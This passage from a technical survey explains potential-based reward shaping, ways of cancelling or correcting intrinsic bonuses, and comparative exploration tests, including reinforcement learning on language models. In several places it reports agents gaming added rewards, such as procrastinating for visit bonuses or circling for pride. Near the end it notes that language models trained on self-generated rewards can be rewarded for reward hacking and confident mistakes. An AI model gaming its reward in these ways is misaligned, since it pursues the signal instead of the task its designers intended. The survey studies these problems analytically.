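γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it chooses its first action. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero as N grows. The same argument works from any later state s, so the added reward lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s) and doesn't change their ranking.

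If the task can end, the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. Suppose a trap ends the episode and has a potential of 5 because it lies near the exit. An agent that falls in on its second step keeps 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 of added reward, which could easily be more than the exit is worth.

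Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the task reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment, as with the dictation task in the previous section.

The best potential would be the state's true value under the best policy. The best actions would then have a value of zero and all others a negative value, leaving little to learn. The designer doesn't know these values but can often estimate them. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, each step had a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80% of the time, so they gave a cell ten steps from the goal a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. This sped up learning, and so did potentials half that size.

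If an agent stores its values in a table, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting each entry at the state's potential, Φ(s). Optimistic initialisation is a special case of this.

### A reward for improved well-being is almost neutral

A robot that receives reward for improvements in its well-being W comes close to meeting the theorem's condition. Its added reward at step t is

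W(t) − W(t−1) = [γ × W(t) − W(t−1)] + (1 − γ) × W(t)

The part in square brackets is a potential term with W as the potential. The remaining term is a small reward for being well. It does not cancel, and with γ = 0.99 it equals a hundredth of W per step.

In a task that never ends, these leftovers add up to a weighted average of the robot's future well-being. If W lies between 0 and 1, this average is at most 1, while a reward equal to W itself could add up to 100. The robot might therefore give up task reward worth at most 1 to stay comfortable. Multiplying W(t) by γ removes this distortion if W depends only on the state (which could include the battery level) and is zero wherever the task ends.

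### Why boredom and pride do not fit the original theorem

The 1999 theorem covers rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. A boredom signal also depends on what the agent has already learned. Entering the same corridor from the same room might earn 0.5 on the first visit and nothing on the tenth, so no fixed set of potentials can reproduce the signal. The same problem applies to a pride signal based on the last twenty attempts, because an agent's past successes can't be determined from its location in the maze.

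A flat penalty for lack of progress also isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy unchanged, even if it doesn't depend on history. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests reward functions written by a language model, acknowledges that its stagnation penalties carry no such guarantee. It adds that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers.

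### Potentials that change during training

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The program uses a state's potential at the moment the agent enters it and must use the same number when the agent leaves, so the terms cancel as before. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential function throughout training.

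The pairing can easily break when an agent retrains on stored steps. Suppose the corridor's potential has risen from 5 to 8 since the agent passed through. If the program uses the new potential for entering the corridor and the old one for leaving it, a surplus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 remains when γ = 0.9. Recalculating both terms with the new potential avoids the surplus, but the agent's reward function then changes whenever the potential does.

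Bahrpeyma also warns against overstating the guarantee when the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored data. The cancellation then applies to a larger system that includes the learner, which isn't the same as preserving the best policy in the original environment.

Lidayan and colleagues explicitly use such a larger system, with a potential that depends on everything the agent has experienced, such as the number of different states it has visited. If that number is 50 and γ is 0.99, a step to a new state earns 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49, and a step to a familiar one earns −0.5. They prove that such a reward never changes which *learning algorithm* is best, which matters when one program trains another to learn.

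For an ordinary agent, they also need the potential to have an upper limit and never decrease. Once the potential is close to its limit, the agent cannot raise it much further, so the agent's policy can be only slightly worse than the best one for the task. A pride signal based on the agent's highest success rate so far would meet both conditions, but one based on its recent success rate would not, because that rate can fall.

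### Repaying the bonus

Another way to keep a history-dependent bonus from changing the best policy is to subtract it later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, do this on the last step of each episode. Because later rewards count for less, the amount subtracted must be larger than the bonus. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 two steps before the end requires subtracting 0.2/0.81 = 0.247 on the last step, which has the same discounted value as the original 0.2.

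The proof relies on the method later subtracting every bonus it gives the agent. At any moment, future bonuses and their subtractions cancel, so only the subtraction of earlier bonuses remains. The agent can no longer change that amount, so it can't affect the choice of action. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later, which rules out rewards for empowerment but allows most curiosity rewards.

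If the bonus is always positive, the agent receives small gains throughout the episode and one large loss at the end. It may temporarily learn that places it reaches late are bad, which is unhelpful when the goal is one of them. A *normalised* version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each individual bonus before calculating the final deduction.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the idea as *generalised reward matching*. This method cancels each bonus by deducting from the agent's later rewards, all at once or in parts, at any time up to the end of the episode. They prove that in episodic tasks, every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form. They tested fixed delays. With γ = 0.99, a deduction of 0.221 cancels a bonus of 0.2 given ten steps earlier.

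They tested both kinds of repayment in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent's nth visit to a cell in an episode gives a bonus of α/n. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the plain bonus encourages what they call procrastination. When the agent is about to reach the goal, each step of waiting reduces the goal's value by about 0.005, but the second, third and fourth visits to a cell give bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent therefore does better to wait three steps before finishing.

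| Visit bonus (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Training steps until performance settled | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never settled | 635 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Never settled | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after ten steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after one step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

Repayment after ten steps gave a much shorter route than the plain bonus and took a fifth of the training time. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, so we can't tell how much luck contributed. In an easier setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, every agent, including the one without a bonus, needed 36 or 37 steps after training. The normalised end-of-episode version took slightly longer to train than the plain bonus in that setting.

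Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned too early that the bonus would be cancelled and began to ignore it. With a longer delay, the agent takes longer to learn about the cancellation, so the bonus can guide it in the meantime. But its estimates of reward also stay wrong for longer, which may be why the one-step delay produced the shortest routes.

### Fading the bonus or correcting it

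In 2022, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, which steadily reduces the weight of the added reward to zero. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the added reward can't affect which policy is best. They had found that an earlier method for turning any added reward into a potential difference preserved the best policy only for the first action of an episode.

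Forbes and colleagues introduced action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) in 2025. This method adjusts the bonus only if it would change which actions the agent prefers. The agent separately estimates its future task reward and its future bonuses. For each action, the program compares their total with the total the agent expects from its current policy.

Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 2 in bonuses, a total of 12. The agent has three actions, which this policy takes 30%, 20% and 50% of the time:

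| Action | Task value | Bonus now | Later bonuses | Total | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle the pillar | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 | Slightly more than −2 in size |
| Look into a side room | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 | None |
| Head for the exit | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | +1 |

Circling is worse for the task than the current policy, but its bonus makes it look better, so the program cuts the bonus until the total is just under 12. The side room is also worse for the task, but its bonus is too small to make it look better than the current policy, so the agent keeps the full bonus. Heading for the exit is better for the task but looks worse because it earns no bonuses, so the program raises its total to 12.

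The program recalculates the corrections as the agent's policy changes. The proof requires accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would improve. Unlike the repayment methods, this method doesn't require episodes and allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does.

Because the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction. Waiting may also help because, before the agent finds any task reward, all its actions have the same task value, so none counts as worse for the task. The correction would then raise every below-average bonus and never lower any, making the bonus a weaker guide to unexplored places.

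### Adjusting the weight under a constraint

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) leaves the bonus unchanged and adjusts its weight. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues train two policies, one on the task reward plus the bonus and the other on the task reward alone. The first policy must earn as much task reward as the second. A number α sets the penalty for earning less, so increasing α reduces the bonus's weight.

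Training alternates between two stages. In one, the task-only policy gathers experience and the program improves the mixed policy. In the other, the two policies swap roles. The program updates α at the end of each stage that improves the mixed policy.

This arrangement suits sparse rewards. While neither policy has found any task reward, the constraint does not limit the agent's exploration. If the bonus leads the mixed policy to a reward, the task-only policy can learn from that experience, which raises the standard for both.

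However, if the task-only policy misses a better route, the mixed policy can miss it too and still satisfy the constraint. Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO has not been proven to keep the best policies unchanged, and that it needs an additional network and more computation.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared the repayment, fading and correction methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using the novelty bonus that led to the skull dance. They did not include EIPO. All the agents learned with PPO, and each run took about 30 hours.

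| Treatment of the novelty bonus | Runs | Task score compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid at the end of the episode | 1 per version | Never scored |
| Repaid after one step | 10 per version | Lower (p = 0.031; normalised, p = 0.009) |
| Faded to zero by halfway | 20 | Good at first, then lower (p = 0.059) |
| Corrected from the start (ADOPS) | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |
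| Correction phased in (ADOPES) | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

Subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode failed because each bonus is first scaled up to offset discounting. A bonus from the first step is multiplied by 1/γ^(N−1), where N is the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the multiplier is about 23,000, so a bonus of 0.2 leads to a penalty of nearly 4,600. Episodes in this game can last 4,500 steps, which gives a multiplier of more than 10^19. Forbes and colleagues found penalties of this size in their data. The agents quickly converged on standing still as the best action and stopped exploring.

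One run per version would normally be weak evidence, but the cause here is clear. That cause also explains why the same method could work in DoorKey, where γ = 0.995 and episodes last at most 640 steps, so the multiplier can't exceed about 25.

To choose a delay, the researchers tried a range of values in single runs. Shorter delays did consistently better, but even a one-step delay did worse than leaving the bonus unchanged. With a one-step delay, if two successive bonuses are both 0.2, the agent receives 0.2 − 0.2/0.99, or about −0.002. The subtraction cancels almost all of the bonus except where novelty changes sharply from one step to the next.

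The agents whose intrinsic reward faded lost their early gains as its weight approached zero, and they never recovered. In the second half of training, they were learning from the task reward alone and no longer had an incentive to explore.

The advantage of ADOPES over the plain bonus is less certain than it looks from the p-value alone, because Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of the correction. A common rule for three comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.017. The evidence that correcting the bonus works better than fading it is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions.

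Part of the improvement might also come from simply reducing the bonus. The fading agents did well while their bonus was shrinking, which suggests that the standard weight was too high. A version of ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than the other agents, but Forbes and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, a plain bonus at half weight.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems concern the policy an agent would follow if it had learned everything about its rewards. They don't limit how long learning takes or how badly the agent behaves during it. Giving every state a potential of zero satisfies the original theorem but leaves the rewards unchanged. Giving states near the exit the lowest potentials also satisfies it, although this steers the agent away from the exit early in learning.

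Cancelling the bonuses at the end of the episode is the extreme case. A penalty of 10^19, discounted back to the first step, is no larger than the bonuses it cancels, so the agent's best policy doesn't change. But a neural network has to learn from the undiscounted penalty alongside rewards smaller than 1.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential measurably changed how well potential-based shaping worked with neural networks, even though the constant should not affect an agent's choices.

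Laud and DeJong's theory addresses learning speed through the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether it was a good one. When added rewards keep this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole environment. This result favours immediate, informative feedback, whereas taking bonuses back at the end of an episode relies on the agent being slow to discover that they are worthless.

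Preserving the best policy may also be the wrong aim for an agent that could never reach it, as Singh and colleagues argued.

### Applying these methods to boredom and pride

The bonuses in these tests measured novelty, through visit counts in DoorKey and a network's prediction errors in Montezuma's Revenge. None of the tests used a boredom or pride signal, but the repayment methods would also apply to those signals as long as each depends only on what the agent has already done.

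In the earlier corridor example, a boredom penalty of 0.1 per step made quitting better than a 60-step walk to a goal worth 5. If the program gives back all the deducted reward at the end of the episode, then without discounting the walk earns 5 and quitting at any point earns 0, so walking is again the best policy. However, an agent that hasn't yet found the goal still loses 0.1 with every further step and immediately gets back what it lost if it quits, so it may quit before it learns what the walk is worth.

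The agent that receives 0.2 of pride per step for circling a pillar needs a different schedule for deducting that reward. A deduction at the end of the episode never happens if the agent never leaves and nothing else ends the episode. If each 0.2 is instead followed by a deduction of 0.221 ten steps later, circling is worth nothing in the long run, and the agent does better to take the exit.

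## What comparative tests show about exploration and learning

Most researchers who have tested emotion-like rewards also designed them, and often built the test environment too. In the 52 papers that Moerland and colleagues surveyed in 2017, the results were generally favourable. Depending on the study, agents with emotions earned more reward, learned faster, collided less often or switched more sensibly between goals. Many of the papers on learning performance included an agent without emotions for comparison.

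The survey is much more critical of the tests. Moerland and colleagues found no paper that borrowed its scenario from other emotion research or from reinforcement learning in general, and no scenario that other researchers had reproduced. Most of the environments were small, so it was unclear whether the methods would work in complex ones. Some researchers who used questionnaires reported only some of the questions, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a finding.

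When the same person designs the reward and the test, the test can easily favor the reward, as in Tiwari's pole-balancing task. Researchers are also less likely to publish results for a reward that failed, although Gadanho and Hallam did. Many published successes are therefore weak evidence that the signals would help on other tasks.

Testing several reward signals in the same environment with the same learner gives better evidence. The broadest such tests cover novelty, surprise and learning progress, which are closer to boredom than to pride, fear or dissatisfaction.

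### Fourteen rewards in one testbed

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a deliberately simple setting. The agent stays in one place and chooses which of several sources of numbers to observe. A separate predictor for each source estimates its current average. The agent receives no task reward, and the score is the average error across all the predictors.

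The basic version has four sources. One is constant, two produce random noise around a fixed average, and one drifts unpredictably. A sensible agent samples all four, soon drops the constant one, drops the noisy ones once it has learned their averages, and then mostly samples the drifting one.

After each observation, the predictor moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error. One of the 14 rewards, *weight change*, is the size of this move, α × |error|. If α is fixed, noise keeps the estimate moving forever, so the agent keeps earning reward from noise (the noisy-TV problem). Linke and colleagues therefore also tested what they call *introspective* predictors, which adjust their own α. α rises when successive errors have the same sign, because the estimate is lagging behind, and falls when the signs keep alternating, because the errors are then probably noise.

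The table shows the average weight-change reward for an agent that watches one source continuously. The calculation uses the noise and drift from the basic test, with illustrative values of α.

| Predictor | Noisy source | Drifting source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed α of 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Self-adjusted α (0.001 for noise, 0.5 for drift) | 0.0008 | 0.146 |

As expected, rewarding weight change drew agents to the noisy sources when α was fixed, but produced the lowest error of any reward, 0.108, when α was self-adjusted. Two other rewards came close, at 0.109 and 0.110, while rewarding the squared error gave 0.292. Self-adjustment roughly halved the error overall, so it mattered more than the choice among the better rewards.

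A harder version had eight sources, including one that occasionally jumped. Weight change clearly beat random choice and every other reward. An approximation of *Bayesian surprise* (how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs) and the variance of the predictions both did worse than random choice, because agents given these rewards watched the jumping source almost all the time.

Learning progress did poorly as a reward. In the basic version with fixed α, only one of the 12 settings shown led to sensible behaviour, and with self-adjusted α none did. A fast predictor follows the drifting source with a small, steady error. Because the error no longer falls, measured progress is close to zero, even though the predictor would quickly become inaccurate if it stopped learning. A boredom signal that depends on falling error would therefore make the agent leave a source that needs constant attention.

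Tuning doesn't explain this result. Linke and colleagues tested over 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, with 200 runs of each, and reported the best settings for every reward. Learning progress had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances to perform well, while weight change had none.

The test still leaves out much of what makes exploration difficult. The agent never has to travel to a source, and what it learns has no consequences. Learning progress does poorly when sources drift, but that wouldn't matter in a world that doesn't change.

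### Sixty Atari games

Other comparisons measured how curiosity affects performance on a task. An early one, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), added a prediction-error bonus to a deep Q-network in 14 Atari games. The agents learned significantly faster than with random exploration, but in one game, Q*bert, the bonus lowered the score. After an abrupt change in the game, the prediction model adapted too slowly, so almost every state earned a similar bonus and the agent had no guidance on where to explore.

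Over the next few years, exploration research concentrated on Montezuma's Revenge, where published scores rose from 6,600 points in 2016 to 400,000 in 2019. But the agents differed in more than their exploration methods. One agent with an exploration bonus trained on 100 million frames, and another trained on 1.97 billion with a different learning algorithm.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences. In this study, first presented at a conference in 2020, they gave every agent the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and normally 200 million frames. Rainbow is an improved deep Q-network that replays stored experiences more often if they produced large errors. The researchers tested four bonuses:

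- Two were *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens. They differ in the model that makes the estimate, and one of these models is called CTS.
- One was the random-network bonus that led to the skull dance.
- One was the error in predicting features that the agent can influence.

They compared these with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action, and with *noisy networks*, which add adjustable noise to the agent's network and leave the reward unchanged.

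In Montezuma's Revenge, agents using three of the four bonuses scored about 5,000 points, far more than agents using ε-greedy exploration. The newer random-network bonus did no better than the older pseudo-counts, so progress on this game may come more from better learning algorithms and longer training than from better bonuses.

In six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration or worse. Across all 60 games, gains in a few roughly cancelled losses in others. The table shows average scores a quarter of the way through training.

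| Game | ε-greedy | Random-network bonus | CTS pseudo-count | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 904 |
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 4,433 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 63.9 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 6,489 | 4,959 | 13,982 |

The pseudo-count bonus nearly quadrupled the score in Seaquest but made the agent almost useless in Robotank. All the agents did equally well in Freeway. Rainbow scores over 33 in that game without any added reward, so a stronger learner might not need the intrinsic fear that helped Lipton and colleagues' agent.

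Researchers drew misleading conclusions from Montezuma's Revenge because the game is so unusual. The methods that did best on it tended to do worse on the full set of games, yet researchers usually tuned a bonus on this game and then tried it on a few others. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether this tuning explained the poor results by tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games instead. Scores improved on those five games, but the bonuses still had no general advantage. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except with the random-network bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

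Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. If the agent encounters a rare but important event, Rainbow can replay it many times, so the agent has less need to return to it. The tests used each bonus without the other techniques its inventors had combined it with. This isolates the effect of the bonus but may understate what a complete system can do.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

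Newer tests also give mixed results. The 2025 comparison of ways to correct a novelty bonus used Montezuma's Revenge, so it is weak evidence about other games.

Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, tested two signals on agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. A network compresses each image and reconstructs it. *Novelty* is how much the reconstruction differs from the original, and *surprise* is the error in predicting the next compressed image. If the reconstruction has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, novelty is 0.1, and adding a surprise of 0.05 gives 0.15. This sum can serve as an added reward, as a priority for replaying stored experiences, or as both.

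They used five standard tasks, ran each method five times with shared code, and scored the agents on task reward alone. Using the signals for both purposes gave the best results overall, but not in every task:

- In Cheetah-Run, where a two-legged body must run fast, replay based on the temporal-difference error worked best. Adding surprise to the reward made performance worse.
- In Finger-Spin, where a finger must keep an object turning, the added reward helped agents that replayed experiences at random but harmed those that replayed them by temporal-difference error.

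In most tasks, adding surprise to the reward made little difference to agents that already used surprise to choose which experiences to replay. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better replay, which doesn't change the agent's goal. Yamani and colleagues also report that some competing methods did not match their published performance, so part of the advantage may depend on how the methods were implemented.

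In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026) compared novelty bonuses with a method that sends the agent to the edge of the territory it knows. They ran each method ten times in several small grids. In a grid of four rooms, novelty bonuses worked best for learning the route to the main goal. When the researchers then tested the agents on reaching random places, those with novelty bonuses failed, while agents that had practised many different goals did much better. The agents with novelty bonuses had trained for a single goal, so the result reflects their training as well as the bonus.

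Every agent in these grids received −1 per step and 0 at the goal. If the values start near zero, this reward produces the same optimistic start as Dubey and colleagues' comparison term. In that case, agents without a novelty bonus also had an incentive to explore, which makes the success of novelty bonuses in the four rooms more impressive.

An added reward can also come from a language model. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, the grid from the repayment tests. After each step, a program prompts the language model with what the agent can see, and the model rates from 0 to 10 how much the new state helps with the task. The agent receives this rating, a novelty bonus and the task reward, each with its own weight.

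The agents with both added rewards averaged 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for those with the novelty bonus alone. But each group had only three runs, one of which failed almost completely. The best run, at over 0.6, had no language model. Descriptions of the individual runs suggest that both groups averaged about 0.3 late in training. With so much variation between runs, a gap of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the experiment can't show whether the language model helped. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take more than a hundred runs per group.

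This kind of reward also resembles Marklund and colleagues' doorway example, because it rewards the agent for being in a promising position. If seeing the key and the door gives a reward of 0.01 per step after weighting, then with γ = 0.99, looking at them indefinitely is worth about 1, as much as reaching the goal.

### Language models that learn to reason

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In a common method, the model writes out its reasoning and answer to a problem, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. The model tends to settle on a few ways of reasoning and stop trying others. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, lists five ways to keep a model exploring, including intrinsic rewards and an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from putting too much probability on a single next word.

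Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried a bonus for rare answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and counted how many answers had similar lists. Nearly all the answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts could not distinguish unusual from ordinary reasoning.

Dai and colleagues then used the model's surprise at its answer as a bonus. Surprise here is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens (words or word fragments), where p is the probability the model gave each one. If the typical probability is 0.67, the surprise is 0.4. When training raises the probability to 0.9, the surprise falls to 0.1, so the bonus fades with familiarity much as a boredom signal does. But gibberish is also improbable, and a model can produce unlimited amounts of it. They therefore limited the bonus to a fixed fraction of the task reward and reduced its weight during training.

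Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus equals the surprise up to a limit of 0.25.

| Answer | Surprise | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.4 | −0.75 |

A correct answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one. The reward is highest for unusual correct answers and lowest for confident wrong ones.

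However, the limit can fail because the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rescales these rewards. It collects several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers are correct and bonuses bring half the rewards to 1.1 and half to 1.25, the rescaled rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong and half right. Cutting the bonuses to a tenth changes the rewards to 1.01 and 1.025, but the rescaled rewards are still −1 and +1. When all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, the bonus therefore determines the update until its weight is almost zero.

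A second version of the method avoids this. It trains several estimates of the expected reward and uses their disagreement as the bonus. The program adds this bonus after calculating how much better or worse than expected an answer was, and caps it at a fraction of that difference, so an answer that was exactly as good as expected gets no bonus.

Dai and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO and PPO without the bonuses on four mathematics benchmarks. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the gain was about three percentage points, or about one more of the 30 problems set each year. This gain is useful but much smaller than the doubled and tripled scores in some grid experiments, perhaps because the model can already solve some problems and so receives task reward from the start.

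*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes a simpler option, a limited term based on the model's uncertainty about its next word. The term shrinks automatically as the model becomes more confident. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares its bonus for diverse answers with an existing bonus for unlikely answers, a more demanding baseline than training without a bonus.

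All these methods are riskier when no program can check the answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the main reward depends on how consistently the model's lines of reasoning support an answer, and a curiosity reward encourages variety. Both rewards come from the model's own output, so a confident, consistent mistake can earn a high reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* leaves unresolved how to encourage exploration without encouraging reward hacking when answers can't be checked this way.

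### What a fair test needs

A test can show that a boredom or pride signal helps only if it rules out simpler explanations. The most basic requirement is that every method, including the one without an added reward, gets the same number of tuning attempts. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses but left noisy networks at their original settings. Because this favoured the bonuses, their poor results are more convincing.

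The baseline should include a simple way to explore, because an agent that has almost no reason to explore is too easy to beat. This could be optimistic initial values in a grid, noisy networks in a large game, or an entropy bonus or more random sampling of words for a language model.

A test also needs a control reward with the same statistics as the signal but no information about what the agent is doing, because an added reward's average size, its variability and any fading over time can each change behaviour on their own. One such control replays the rewards from another agent's run. Yu and colleagues did this in their boredom experiment, and the replayed rewards did almost as well as the real signal. Neither the Atari comparison nor the image-based tests included a control with matched statistics.

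Comparative tests should score agents on task reward alone, measured after training with the added reward switched off. Otherwise, an agent can score well by collecting the added reward. Quadros and colleagues use "total reward" for both the sum the agent learns from and the results of individual runs, so it is unclear whether their scores include the added reward.

The designer should fix the signal and its weight before testing them in new environments. Sequeira and colleagues did not do this in their Pac-Man experiment. The tests should include easy environments, since a bonus that helps in a difficult maze may slow the agent down in simple ones.
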